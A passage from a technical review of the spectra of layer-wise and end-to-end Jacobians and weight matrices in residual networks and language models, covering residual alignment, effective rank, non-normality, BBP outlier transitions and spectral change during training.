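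The evidence for the rank bound is a gap in the spectrum. On CIFAR-10, the ten largest singular values, one for each class, were clearly larger than the next ten. Across networks trained on 4, 6, 8, 10 and 100 classes, the number of aligned directions grew with the number of classes.

In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, the reciprocal of the largest singular value grew approximately linearly with block number $i$ after block 5, with a slope of 0.992. Exact $1/i$ scaling of the singular value would give a slope of 1. This fit covers only about eleven blocks of one network.

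The equal spacing follows from the other three properties if each block acts on its input as the linear map $I+R_i$. With two classes, $R_i$ has rank one, and block $i$ multiplies the representation along the shared direction by $1+1/i$. Over $k-1$ blocks the factors telescope:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k-1}\Big(1+\frac1i\Big) = k .$$

Each block thus adds the same amount to the stretch along this direction, so the stretch grows linearly with depth. If every block had the same singular value, the stretch would grow exponentially. Li and Papyan saw exponential growth when they evaluated the Jacobians on the boundary between classes instead of on training images, so the $1/i$ law describes only part of the input space.

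The alignment was absent at initialisation and in trained networks without skip connections. The networks without skips had 8 blocks, because 16-block versions did not train. Skipping random blocks during training strengthened the alignment. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, found that skip connections have a related effect on the weights. In trained residual networks, the product of a branch's weight matrices has an unusually large component along the identity, but this component did not appear when they removed the skips.

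The training setup limits how widely these results apply. Li and Papyan used a weight decay of 0.1 for convolutional networks and 0.01 or 0.05 for fully connected ones, while the original residual networks used 0.0001. They report that strong weight decay strengthens the alignment without reducing accuracy. The theory in the previous section also predicts low rank under strong weight decay, so alignment may be weaker at ordinary values. Li and Papyan describe the alignment as a property of networks that generalise well, but their fully connected networks, the type that gave the slope of 0.992, reached only 58.3% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 88% for their convolutional networks.

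### A model with free Jacobians

Li and Papyan proved part of the pattern in a model that treats the residual Jacobians as free matrices instead of deriving them from weights. For an input displacement $\Delta$ with label $y=\pm1$, the model minimises

$$\mathcal L\Big(w^\top \prod_{i=1}^{L}(I+R_i)\,\Delta,\; y\Big)+\frac\lambda2\sum_{i=1}^{L}\|R_i\|_F^2+\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$$

over the matrices $R_i$ and the output vector $w$. The proof improves any candidate solution in three steps.

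1. Rotate the singular vectors of every $R_i$ to match $\Delta$ and $w$. The penalty depends only on singular values, so it does not change, and a trace inequality shows that the output for the correct class cannot fall.
2. Set all but one singular value of each $R_i$ to zero. The network has a single output, so the others only add to the penalty.
3. Replace the remaining singular values by their average. For example, two blocks with values 0.1 and 0.3 stretch the input by $1.1\times1.3=1.43$ at a cost proportional to $0.01+0.09=0.10$. With 0.2 in both, the stretch is 1.44 and the cost 0.08.

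At least one global minimum therefore has aligned, rank-one Jacobians with equal singular values. Equal singular values are consistent with the exponential growth on the class boundary, where the model applies, but they do not explain the $1/i$ law on training images. The theorem does not show that gradient descent finds this minimum, and weight decay in practice penalizes weights rather than Jacobians.

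### Effective rank in language models

Transformers also consist of blocks with skip connections. Fernando and Guitchounts computed the Jacobian of each layer, including the identity term from the skip connection, for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B (42 layers of width 2,560) and OLMo 3 7B. They measured OLMo at three points in its training. The first is the untrained network, so comparing the later two with it separates the effects of training from those of the architecture.

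The ratio of largest to smallest singular value differs widely between the layers of a trained model. In Llama, the median ratio was about $10^6$ in the first five layers, between $10^2$ and $10^3$ in the next fifteen, and between $10^5$ and $10^6$ in the last twelve. Most of this variation comes from the smallest singular value. Ratios near $10^6$ are approximate because the computation used single precision.

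Training moves the blocks of GPT-2 language models away from isometry. Thakur and Khoury found that the layer-wise Jacobians were 5 to 12 times further from orthogonal after training than before. In the smallest model, their measure of this distance rose from 0.025 to 0.297. This happens even though near-isometry can speed up early learning, as Pennington and colleagues found.

Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the mean Jacobians of successive layers and computed the effective rank of the products from their squared singular values. In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the product of all 32 layers. Gemma's full product had an effective rank of 5.9. In OLMo, the effective rank of the full product fell from about 326 before training to 42 after 1.41 million steps.

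These values are approximate. For Llama and for OLMo's products, the computation kept only 512 singular values, so the values of 436 and 326 could not have exceeded 512. A full decomposition of OLMo's last layer before training gave an effective rank of about 4,006. The untrained product may therefore have a much higher effective rank than 326, in which case training reduced it by more than a factor of eight. Multiplying the trained OLMo layers in the opposite order gave an effective rank of 55.5 instead of 42, probably because of the same truncation.

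The only other OLMo checkpoint was at step 471,000. Three checkpoints are too few to show whether the effective rank fell gradually or within a few hundred steps.

The products also do not describe the network at any one input, because each factor is a mean Jacobian for single-token inputs. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, analyse what such averaging does. In four language models, they compared individual Jacobians from a middle layer to the last layer with the mean Jacobian, and found that the mean had a visibly different spectrum. For a unit direction $v$,

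$$\|\bar J v\| = \rho(v)\;\mathbb E\,\|Jv\| ,$$

where $\rho(v)$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the responses to $v$ agree across contexts and token positions. The mean therefore favours directions to which the network responds strongly and consistently. Llama's seven or so effective directions may be the ones that all inputs share, while each input also has others of its own.

### Non-normality

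A matrix is normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, real or complex. Its singular values are then the absolute values of its eigenvalues. In a non-normal matrix the two can differ widely. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

has both eigenvalues equal to 1 but singular values of 3.30 and 0.30, and its effective rank, computed from squares, is 1.05. Replacing the 3 by zero leaves the eigenvalues unchanged and raises the effective rank to 2.

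One measure of non-normality is $\sqrt{1-\sum|\lambda_i|^2/\sum\sigma_i^2}$, which is zero for a normal matrix and 0.90 in the example. Fernando and Guitchounts found that this measure falls from 0.91 in the early layers to 0.47 near the end for Llama's mean Jacobians. The skip connection causes much of this fall. The ratio of the residual Jacobian's norm to the whole layer-wise Jacobian's norm drops from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth, so the identity, which is normal, makes up more of the Jacobian in later layers. The residual Jacobian stays strongly non-normal throughout.

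They also emphasise that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which they interpret as rotation. That proportion is not evidence of learned structure, because a random Gaussian matrix of width 4,096 has about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so almost 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too.

To find out whether non-normality causes the low effective rank, they wrote each mean Jacobian in its Schur form,

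$$J = Q(\Lambda+T)Q^* .$$

Here $Q$ is unitary (the complex counterpart of a rotation), $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and $T$ has non-zero entries only above the diagonal. In the example, $T$ contains the 3. They multiplied $T$ by a constant in every layer and recomputed the effective rank of the full product. In a control, they kept $\Lambda$ and $T$ unchanged and replaced $Q$ with an independent random basis in each layer.

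| Trained model | $T$ unchanged | $T$ removed | $T$ doubled | Random bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 | 45.4 | 2.5 | 16.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 55.5 | 314 | 12.4 | 305 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.9 | 39.3 | 1.6 | – |

Removing $T$ raised the effective rank about sixfold in all three models but barely changed it in untrained OLMo. The structure of $T$ matters as well as its size, because random matrices with the same norm gave effective ranks of 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. Even without $T$, Llama's effective rank is only about 45 out of 4,096, so non-normality explains only part of the loss of rank.

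The control with random bases changes $Q$, which preserves every singular value and eigenvalue of each layer and alters only the relation between layers. With this control, the effective rank more than doubled in Llama and rose more than fivefold in OLMo, so the trained layers must share some directions.

### Whether transformer blocks align

Fernando and Guitchounts tested alignment more directly and found almost none. They compared the 64 leading output directions of each layer with the 64 leading input directions of the next. The average squared overlap was 0.016 in Llama, the same as for random directions, and 0.032 in trained OLMo, twice the random value.

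Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*. They applied the method that Li and Papyan had used for image classifiers to more than 30 language models, computing $U_{j}^\top R_i V_{j}$ for pairs of blocks. This matrix was close to diagonal in trained models but not in untrained ones. They found similar alignment between the Jacobians at different tokens of a prompt.

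One difference is that Aubry and colleagues leave the identity out of their Jacobians. When Fernando and Guitchounts repeated their test without the identity, the overlap in Llama rose only from 0.016 to 0.019, so this difference cannot explain the disagreement there. It matters more in OLMo, where the overlap rose to 0.060 on average and to between 0.09 and 0.15 in layers 6 to 14.

The choice of directions probably matters more. Aubry and colleagues compare output directions with output directions and input directions with input directions. Fernando and Guitchounts compare one layer's outputs with the next layer's inputs. Suppose every block has the same residual Jacobian $R = s\,uv^\top$, with $u$ and $v$ perpendicular unit vectors. The blocks then align perfectly by the first comparison and not at all by the second. Since $R^2=0$, the product of $L$ blocks is

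$$(I+s\,uv^\top)^L = I + Ls\,uv^\top ,$$

so the stretching still accumulates through the skip connections, in proportion to depth. If $u$ and $v$ were equal, it would grow like $(1+s)^L$. Llama resembles the perpendicular case more closely, because the leading input and output directions of its residual Jacobians overlap by less than 0.20 at every layer. Both findings can therefore be true of the same model, and the result with random bases supports this.

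Averaging may also contribute to the discrepancy. Aubry and colleagues used individual Jacobians on real prompts, while Fernando and Guitchounts averaged Jacobians over single-token inputs, which would hide any alignment that changes with context. Computing both comparisons on the same individual Jacobians would show how much each difference in method matters.

Only part of Residual Alignment carries over to language models. Aubry and colleagues found no consistent $1/i$ scaling of the singular values, and most models' representations grow exponentially with depth instead of in equal steps. The rank bound does not constrain these models, because the number of possible next tokens, which corresponds to the number of classes, exceeds the width.

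They also measured the alignment in two Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, at training checkpoints from step 128 to step 143,000. It started low and increased gradually, most clearly between neighbouring layers. This is one of the few time series of Jacobians in large language models, though it tracks singular vectors more than singular values. Yunis found that the weight matrices of neighbouring layers in small networks also begin to align early in training.

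Across models, average alignment correlated strongly with benchmark scores ($R^2=0.8$), more so than parameter count, depth or width did. But the alignment score is hard to interpret. For the $K$ leading singular values $s_k$ of block $i$, collected in the diagonal matrix $S$, it is typically

$$1-\frac{\|U_j^\top R_iV_j - S\|_F}{\sum_k s_k} .$$

Without alignment, $U_j^\top R_iV_j$ is close to zero, and the score is about $1-\sqrt{\sum s_k^2}/\sum s_k$. For ten equal singular values, the score is 0.68. If one of the ten is ten times as large as the others, the score is 0.45. With $K$ equal to a tenth of the width, the setting that gave the $R^2$ of 0.8, a flat spectrum in a model of width 4,096 would score 0.95 with no alignment. So models with flatter spectra score higher, and this may account for some of the correlation.

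Alignment between the layers' Jacobians can also hinder training. *MSign* (2026) identifies it as a mechanism that amplifies exploding gradients when language models become unstable in training. Aubry and colleagues suggest that growing alignment makes optimisation harder as training goes on.

### Sensitivity and generalisation

The link between Jacobians and test performance goes back to work on image classifiers. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), Novak, Bahri and colleagues trained thousands of fully connected networks with up to 65 layers, including 2,160 that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly. For each network, they averaged the Frobenius norm of the end-to-end Jacobian (the square root of the sum of its squared singular values) over test images.

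On all four datasets, networks with a smaller Jacobian norm had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. When networks differed in only one choice, random labels and full-batch training increased both the norm and the gap, while data augmentation reduced both. The norm was also much lower near training images than elsewhere in the input space.

Their Jacobian is the derivative of the class probabilities. The derivative of the raw outputs, before the final softmax, was less predictive, so the result is partly about confidence. With two classes, softmax multiplies the derivative of the difference between the raw outputs by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one class. This factor is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p=0.99$, so a confident network has a small Jacobian even if its raw outputs are sensitive to the input. Accordingly, Novak and colleagues found that some misclassified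 images had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones, although the images with the largest norms were mostly misclassified.

*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extends the link between sensitivity and generalisation to convolutional networks. It reports that dropout and batch normalisation lower both the test loss and the sensitivity to random input perturbations. Sensitivity predicted the test loss even before training, so at least part of the correlation comes from the architecture rather than from how training changes the Jacobian.

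## Outliers that leave the bulk at a critical time

Most of the measurements in the previous section describe networks that had finished training. Random matrix theory predicts how the spectrum changes during training. A weight matrix is the sum of its random initial value and the training updates so far. A direction that training adds can grow for some time while the spectrum stays almost the same. Once its strength passes a threshold, called the BBP transition, one singular value leaves the bulk.

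### A signal hidden in noise

Let $X$ be an $n\times n$ matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance $1/n$. When $n$ is large, its singular values fill the interval from 0 to 2. Suppose we add a signal $\theta uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors independent of $X$. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved what the largest singular value of $X + \theta uv^\top$ converges to as $n$ grows.

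Suppose $X+\theta uv^\top$ has a singular value $z>2$ with output direction $a$ and input direction $b$, so that

$$(X+\theta uv^\top)\,b = z\,a, \qquad (X+\theta uv^\top)^\top a = z\,b .$$

Solving these equations for $a$ and taking the component along $u$ gives

$$u\cdot a \approx \theta\,\varphi(z)\,(v\cdot b), \qquad \varphi(z)=\frac1n\operatorname{tr}\Big[z\,(z^2I-XX^\top)^{-1}\Big].$$

The trace appears because $u$ has no special relation to $X$, so it sees the average over all directions. Solving for $b$ gives the same relation with $u\cdot a$ and $v\cdot b$ exchanged, and the two are consistent only if $\theta\varphi(z)=1$. For Gaussian noise, $\varphi(z)=\frac12\big(z-\sqrt{z^2-4}\big)$, which falls from 1 at the edge of the bulk towards 0. A solution therefore exists only for $\theta>1$, and then

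$$\sigma_1 = \theta+\frac1\theta, \qquad (u\cdot a)^2=(v\cdot b)^2 = 1-\frac{1}{\theta^2}.$$

With $\theta=1.5$, the outlier sits at 2.17 and its squared overlap with the signal is 0.56. With $\theta=0.9$, the largest singular value is still 2 and its singular vectors have no overlap with the signal. An outlier's position varies by order $1/\sqrt n$ across random draws of $X$, so the position is self-averaging.

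The transition is gradual. At $\theta=1.1$, the outlier is at 2.009, less than 0.01 beyond the edge, and at $n=1{,}000$ the edge fluctuates by about that much. The squared overlap is already 0.17, so the signal is detectable in the singular vectors before it is detectable in the singular values. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026) relates the overlap's gradual rise to the shape of the bulk near its edge, where the density of a Gaussian bulk falls to zero like a square root. The paper shows that the overlap jumps at the threshold if the density falls to zero fast enough.

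With orthogonal noise, a signal of any strength produces outliers. Every singular value of $X$ equals one, and a signal of strength $\theta > 0$ moves one singular value up and one down, to $\frac12\big(\sqrt{\theta^2+4}\pm\theta\big)$. For example, a signal of strength 0.1 gives 1.05 and 0.95. In a network with orthogonal initial weights, a learned direction should therefore appear in the weight spectrum immediately.

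### Why the bulk can stay in place

The rest of the spectrum barely notices a low-rank signal. If $P$ has rank $r$, the singular values of $X$ and $X+P$ interlace:

$$\sigma_{i+r}(X)\;\le\;\sigma_i(X+P)\;\le\;\sigma_{i-r}(X).$$

Suppose exactly $k$ singular values of $X$ exceed $x$. The right-hand inequality with $i=k+r+1$ shows that at most $k+r$ singular values of $X+P$ exceed $x$, and the left-hand inequality with $i=k-r$ shows that at least $k-r$ of them exceed $x$. The cumulative spectrum therefore moves by at most $r/n$ at any point, however large $P$ is and however it depends on $X$.

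At width 4,096, a rank-10 update can shift the cumulative spectrum by at most 0.24 percentage points, even if it multiplies the largest singular value by a thousand. By the same bound, a shift of 10 percentage points anywhere in the cumulative spectrum requires a weight change of rank at least 410.

The same bound applies to a layer-wise Jacobian $DW$ while the gates stay fixed, because $DP$ has rank at most $r$. For the end-to-end Jacobian of $L$ layers, the bound becomes $Lr/n$. Each gate that switches can add one to the rank of the change. If a tenth of a layer's gates switch, the layer-wise bound rises to slightly more than 10%, though the bulk may keep its shape if equal numbers of gates open and shut.

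### From the weights to a gated Jacobian

An outlier in a weight matrix need not produce one in the layer-wise Jacobian. The following calculation illustrates this for ReLU at critical initialisation. It assumes that half the gates are open and that gates, signal and noise are all independent.

1. The weights have variance $2/n$, so the noise is $\sqrt2\,X$. The edge of its bulk is $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$, and a signal in the weights becomes visible at $\theta=\sqrt2\approx1.41$.
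2. The gate sets half the rows to zero. Removing them leaves an $n/2\times n$ matrix with the same non-zero singular values.
3. The open neurons carry half of the squared length of $u$, so the signal's strength falls to $\theta/\sqrt2$.
4. Dividing the matrix by $\sqrt2$ restores a noise variance of $1/n$ and leaves a signal of strength $\theta/2$. For a $cn\times n$ matrix with this variance, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi place the threshold at $c^{1/4}$. With $c=\frac12$ the condition is $\theta/2>2^{-1/4}$, or $\theta>2^{3/4}\approx1.68$.

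A formula in Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, gives the same threshold. It requires the squared signal to exceed $\sigma^2/\sqrt{\mathcal A}$ when the noise has variance $\sigma^2/p$, where $p$ is the longer side of the matrix and $\mathcal A$ is the ratio of the longer side to the shorter. Here $\sigma^2=2$, $\mathcal A=2$ and the squared signal is $\theta^2/2$, so the condition is $\theta^2>2\sqrt2$.

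For $\theta$ between 1.41 and 1.68, only the weight matrix has an outlier. At $\theta=2$ both matrices have one. The weight matrix's outlier is at 3.00, well beyond its edge of 2.83, while the Jacobian's is at 2.45, just beyond its edge of 2.41. The squared overlap with the input direction $v$ is 0.5 in the weights and 0.25 in the Jacobian.

Training can break the independence between the gates and the signal. In the gradient formula in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026), the slope of the activation function multiplies each neuron's update, so a ReLU neuron that is shut at some input gets no update from that input. If a fraction $f$ of the squared length of $u$ lies on open neurons, the threshold becomes $2^{1/4}/\sqrt f$. This falls to 1.19 when $f=1$ and is below the weight matrix's own threshold whenever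 $f$ exceeds about 0.71. An update from one training example lies entirely on neurons that were open for that example, but an unrelated input may open only half of them. The same layer's Jacobian can therefore have an outlier at some inputs and none at others.

A spike in the weights affects other matrices differently. *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (2026) adds a rank-one signal to a layer's random weights and studies the conjugate kernel, which measures how similar the layer's outputs are for different inputs. On exclusive-or data, this kernel can have up to five outliers, some of which carry no information about the labels.

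### Signals that depend on the noise

Gradient descent computes every update with the current weights, including their random part, so a learned signal is never fully independent of the noise. For example, suppose $X$ is the earlier square matrix with variance $1/n$, $v$ is chosen independently of it, and $u$ points along $Xv$. Since $Xv$ has length close to one, the full matrix sends $v$ to a vector of length about $1+\theta$, whereas with an independent $u$ the length would be about $\sqrt{1+\theta^2}$. The rest of $X$ is independent of this vector, so only its length matters, and an outlier escapes when the squared length exceeds 2. The threshold is therefore $\theta=1$ for an independent signal, as before, $\sqrt2-1\approx0.41$ for the aligned signal, and $\sqrt2+1\approx2.41$ for a signal that points against $Xv$.

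Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, treat this dependence in general. For a square layer of width $N$, they write the weights after training as

$$W(S) = W(0)+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{t=1}^{S} g(t)\,\phi(t)^\top ,$$

where $\phi(t)$ holds the activations that enter the layer and $g(t)$ the error signals that arrive from above. Each training example at each step contributes one term. In this notation the initial entries have variance of order one, and they divide by the width when they compute the spectrum.

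Their method is dynamical mean-field theory, a technique from physics that replaces a large network by one typical neuron per layer and works out the statistics of its inputs self-consistently. It yields two kinds of averages. Correlations measure how similar the activations, or the error signals, are at two different times. Responses measure how strongly these vectors depend on the initial noise. Lauditi and colleagues assemble the averages into a $4S\times4S$ matrix $A(z)$. An outlier with squared singular value $z$ exists when

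$$\det A(z)=0$$

has a solution outside the bulk. The critical time is the first time at which such a solution appears.

With a single term and unit noise variance, the determinant reduces to a short equation. Let $\mathcal G(z)=\frac1n\operatorname{tr}(zI-XX^\top)^{-1}$. Then

$$\frac{1}{\mathcal G(z)}-1 = \begin{cases}\theta^2 & \text{if } u \text{ is independent of } X,\\ \theta^2+2\theta & \text{if } u \text{ points along } Xv.\end{cases}$$

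The left side equals 1 at the edge of the bulk and grows beyond it, so the equation reproduces the thresholds 1 and 0.41. The extra $2\theta$ comes from the response terms.

The general condition comes from a physicist's calculation, not a rigorous proof. It covers nonlinear networks of any fixed depth as the width goes to infinity with the batch size and number of steps fixed. It also covers deep linear networks whose width, input dimension and amount of data grow together. Lauditi and colleagues tested it on a tanh network with three hidden layers that learned a quadratic function of one direction in a ten-dimensional input. The predicted outliers matched the simulated ones.

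The size of the outliers depends on how much the features change. In their model, a multiplier on the network's output controls this change, and the weight updates are proportional to the multiplier. In the lazy regime, the updates are too small to push any singular value out of the bulk. The network still fits its training data, so a spectrum without outliers does not show that a network has failed to learn.

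### Few outputs and many outputs

Lauditi and colleagues also measured weight spectra in networks too complicated for their equations. In residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, they tracked one convolution in the first residual block. The bulk of its spectrum stayed in place over thousands of training steps while a few singular values separated from it, much as the theory predicts. A later section compares the different widths.

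On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, however, the bulk of an 18-layer residual network of width 256 shifted to the left and a tail grew beyond its right edge. The spectra of GPT-style language models changed even more. These models had six layers and widths from 192 to 1,536, and trained on 4 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text. Lauditi and colleagues compared the models' weights before and after training and found that a fixed bulk with a few outliers could not describe the result.

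They attribute the difference to the number of outputs. In a linear network, the error signal that reaches a hidden layer is a combination of one vector per output, so a gradient step has rank at most $C$, the number of outputs. With ten classes and a width of 2,048, one step can move the cumulative spectrum by at most 0.5%, by the interlacing bound. Later steps could add new directions, but Lauditi and colleagues find that the learned signals typically stay in a low-dimensional space. A language model of width 768 with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has no such limit, because it has far more outputs than neurons per layer.

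To support this, they solved a linear network in which the number of outputs grows in proportion to the width. After one gradient step, the update is a product of independent random matrices, and the bulk changes shape. They could not extend the calculation to later steps, because training then correlates the layers. Interlacing establishes that the weights of the ImageNet and C4 models changed by matrices of high rank, but not why. The CIFAR-10 and C4 runs differ in architecture and data as well as in the number of outputs, so an experiment that varied only the number of outputs would be a better test.

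Forner and colleagues worked out what a high-rank signal does to a noisy matrix. They gave a fraction $\rho$ of the directions the same signal strength $\theta$, independent of the noise. The signal's singular values then form a band of their own instead of isolated points, and the bulk changes shape too. For a square matrix with unit noise, the band separates from the bulk at

$$\theta^2 \approx 1+2.4\,\rho^{1/3}.$$

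The squared threshold rises from 1 to about 1.24 if one direction in a thousand carries signal, and to about 1.5 if one in a hundred does. The exponent comes from comparing two distances. Just above the threshold, a single outlier lies about $\delta^2$ beyond the edge, up to a constant, where $\delta=\theta^2-1$. Repulsion between the outliers spreads them over a band of width about $\sqrt{\rho\,\delta}$. A gap can open only when $\delta^2$ exceeds this width, which requires $\delta$ to be of order $\rho^{1/3}$.

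The derivation uses the replica method, another non-rigorous technique from physics, and the predicted densities agreed with simulations of 2,000 by 1,000 matrices. Below the separation threshold, a high-rank signal can distort the bulk without producing a gap. Counting outliers would then miss most of the learned signal.

### Outliers that return to the bulk

Further training can also hide a previously visible signal. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, show this for a single $N\times N$ linear layer $A$, so $A$ is also the network's end-to-end Jacobian. The correct map is $\theta vv^\top$, and the network is trained on $M\ge N$ examples whose outputs contain random noise.

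The layer learns each input direction at its own speed. If the matrix of training inputs has singular value $\lambda$ along a direction, the three parts of $A$ along it scale as

$$\underbrace{e^{-\lambda^2t}}_{\text{initial weights}},\qquad \underbrace{\theta\,(1-e^{-\lambda^2t})}_{\text{signal}},\qquad \underbrace{(1-e^{-\lambda^2t})/\lambda}_{\text{label noise}} .$$

Coeurdoux and colleagues study the eigenvalues of $A+A^\top$, which are easier to compute than the singular values of $A$. If every $\lambda$ equals one, their condition for an outlier simplifies to

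$$\theta > \sqrt{\frac{1}{(e^t-1)^2}+\frac{N}{2M}} .$$

The right side only decreases with time. With $M=N$, a signal of strength 1 leaves the bulk at $t=0.88$ and stays outside it, and a signal of strength below 0.71 never leaves.

The outcome changes when some directions are slow. Let half of the $\lambda$ equal 1 and the other half 0.1. The slow half learns a hundred times more slowly and ends up with ten times as much label noise. At $t=5$, the layer has learned 99% of the signal in the fast half and 5% in the slow half, and solving their equations with $M=N$ puts the threshold near its minimum of about 1.7. It then climbs towards 6.6 as label noise fills the slow half. This gives three regimes:

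- Below about 1.7, the signal never produces an outlier.
- Between about 1.7 and 6.6, an outlier escapes and the bulk later reabsorbs it. A signal of strength 6 is visible from about $t=0.3$ to about $t=160$.
- Above about 6.6, an outlier escapes and stays outside.

In the middle regime, one can recover the signal from the leading eigenvector only by stopping early. The best stopping time, defined as the time when the overlap with $v$ is largest, lay inside the window in all the paper's numerical calculations. The paper does not derive the test error. It states the division into three regimes as a theorem, but the theorem also requires the threshold curve to fall and then rise at most once, and the evidence for that shape is numerical. Simulations with a continuous range of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 5 showed the same three regimes.

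The result does not transfer directly to singular values, because adding the transpose can cancel parts of $A$. If $A$ is a quarter-turn rotation, for example, the sum is zero. Coeurdoux and colleagues chose the sum because $AA^\top$ is much harder to analyze. They do not claim that the model describes the heavy-tailed spectra of deep networks.

### Outliers and trainability

Park and colleagues propose that the BBP transition explains which step sizes and initial variances let a network train well. Their exact results also concern one linear layer, but with unlimited, noise-free data and uncorrelated inputs. Gradient descent with step size $\epsilon$ towards a rank-one target $uv^\top$ gives

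$$W_t = (1-\epsilon)^t\,W_0+\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\big]\,uv^\top .$$

Here the bulk shrinks, unlike in the CIFAR-10 networks, because the layer has as many outputs as rows and the gradient removes the initial noise from all of them. For a square layer with initial variance $\sigma_W^2/N$ and $\epsilon<1$, the outlier escapes at

$$t_c = -\frac{\log(1+\sigma_W)}{\log(1-\epsilon)} .$$

With $\sigma_W=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the critical time is 69 steps. By then the noise has shrunk to half its initial size and the signal has grown to one half, so their ratio has reached the threshold.

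A plot of the largest singular value would not reveal when the outlier escapes. The value starts at 2, has fallen to 1 when the outlier escapes, continues down to 0.83 and then climbs back to 1. The loss does not reveal the escape either, because the distance between $W_t$ and the target shrinks by the same factor $1-\epsilon$ at every step, before and after $t_c$. $W_t$ converges to the target for every step size below 2, so an outlier eventually appears whenever training converges. In the model where the mathematics is exact, the transition determines when the signal becomes visible in the spectrum but does not affect whether the layer learns it.

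The connection to trainability in nonlinear networks is therefore a conjecture. Park and colleagues can calculate the effect of the first step. For a square layer with $\sigma_W=1$, a single update produces an outlier if the step size exceeds 0.5 in the linear case and about 1.33 with ReLU. In deeper networks the gradient no longer separates into a part from the current weights and a part from the target, except in the first layer. For later steps, Park and colleagues rely on simulations. After 75 simulated steps, the boundaries calculated for the first step still roughly separated the regimes.

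They also trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to predict people's ages from photographs in the UTKFace dataset, over a grid of step sizes and initial variances. After 300 epochs, the test error was low only in a central region of the grid. Networks in this region learned similar leading input directions from different random seeds. With smaller steps, the directions from different seeds were no more similar than random ones. With very large steps, only the first direction agreed between seeds, and the leading directions largely followed the principal components of the images, which do not depend on the ages.

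The conjecture predicts this pattern, but slow or lazy training could also produce it. With small steps, a network with large initial weights may be in the lazy regime, and one with small initial weights may still be on its first plateau after 300 epochs. In both cases the leading directions would look random and the test error would be high, whether or not the BBP transition contributed.

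## Abrupt changes observed along training runs

In the limit of infinite width, an outlier leaves the bulk at a definite time, but it moves away from the edge very slowly at first. Whether such a change is abrupt depends on the meaning of the word, and papers on training use it in three ways:

- A change is fast if it takes up a small part of the training run.
- A change sharpens with size if it takes up a smaller and smaller part of the run as the network grows.
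- A change is singular if some quantity, or one of its derivatives, jumps in a limit theory.

The BBP transition is singular but can be slow. A linear network learns a mode smoothly, along a sigmoid curve. Smaller initial weights lengthen the plateau before the rise but not the rise itself, so the ratio of the rise time to the plateau time goes to zero as the initial weights vanish.

A logarithmic time axis can also make late changes look steep, because the interval from step 10,000 to step 20,000 is only as wide as the interval from step 10 to step 20. Few of the experiments below vary the size of the network, so most of them show at best that a change was fast.

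### The first epochs

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the neural tangent kernel of image classifiers through training. The kernel changed rapidly in the first two to three epochs and then at a steady rate. Those early epochs also determined which region of low loss the network would end up in. Because the kernel mixes the Jacobians of the upper layers with the activations, its rapid change is not direct evidence that the Jacobians changed abruptly.

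In language models, the shape of the weight spectra also changes mostly at the beginning of training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters and LLaMA models with 0.5 and 2 billion. They used cosine similarity to compare each weight matrix with its final version, and did the same separately for its list of singular values. In the smallest model, the singular values reached nearly their final proportions by about step 1,000, while the weights were still far from their final values. Over the same 1,000 steps, the validation loss fell from about 10 to about 4, then declined slowly. The change in the normalised spectrum from one measurement to the next peaked at about $10^{-2}$ and settled near $10^{-4}$.

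Part of this contrast comes from the measure. Singular values are never negative, so any two spectra have a fairly high cosine similarity. A flat spectrum and one that falls linearly to zero have a similarity of 0.87, while two unrelated weight matrices have a similarity near zero. The spectrum therefore starts much closer to its final value by this measure than the weights do. The paper's theorem also gives little information about learning. For a one-layer transformer whose weight norms keep growing, it bounds the per-step change in the normalised spectrum by a multiple of $\eta/\|W\|$. A step cannot move any singular value by more than the step's size, so the relative changes shrink as the weights grow.

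The shape of the spectrum can still change much later. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) trained one-billion-parameter models on 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens. The spectra of the attention heads had a smooth heavy tail at 20 billion tokens, but outliers and several narrow peaks at 100 and 400 billion. A cosine similarity could easily miss such peaks. The models came from separate runs with separate learning-rate schedules, so the comparison does not show how quickly the peaks form within a run.

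Borodin and colleagues also trained finished models further on specialised text such as mathematics. The weight spectra hardly changed, and restoring the old singular values in the new weights did not affect the models' quality, so the models had adapted through their singular vectors.

The singular values of the end-to-end Jacobian depend on how the layers' singular vectors line up. The Jacobian could therefore still change late in training, even suddenly, after the weight spectra have settled, but neither group measured it.

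### Large steps and the edge of stability

Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ on the quadratic $\frac12\lambda x^2$ multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step. It converges only if this factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, which means

$$\lambda < \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

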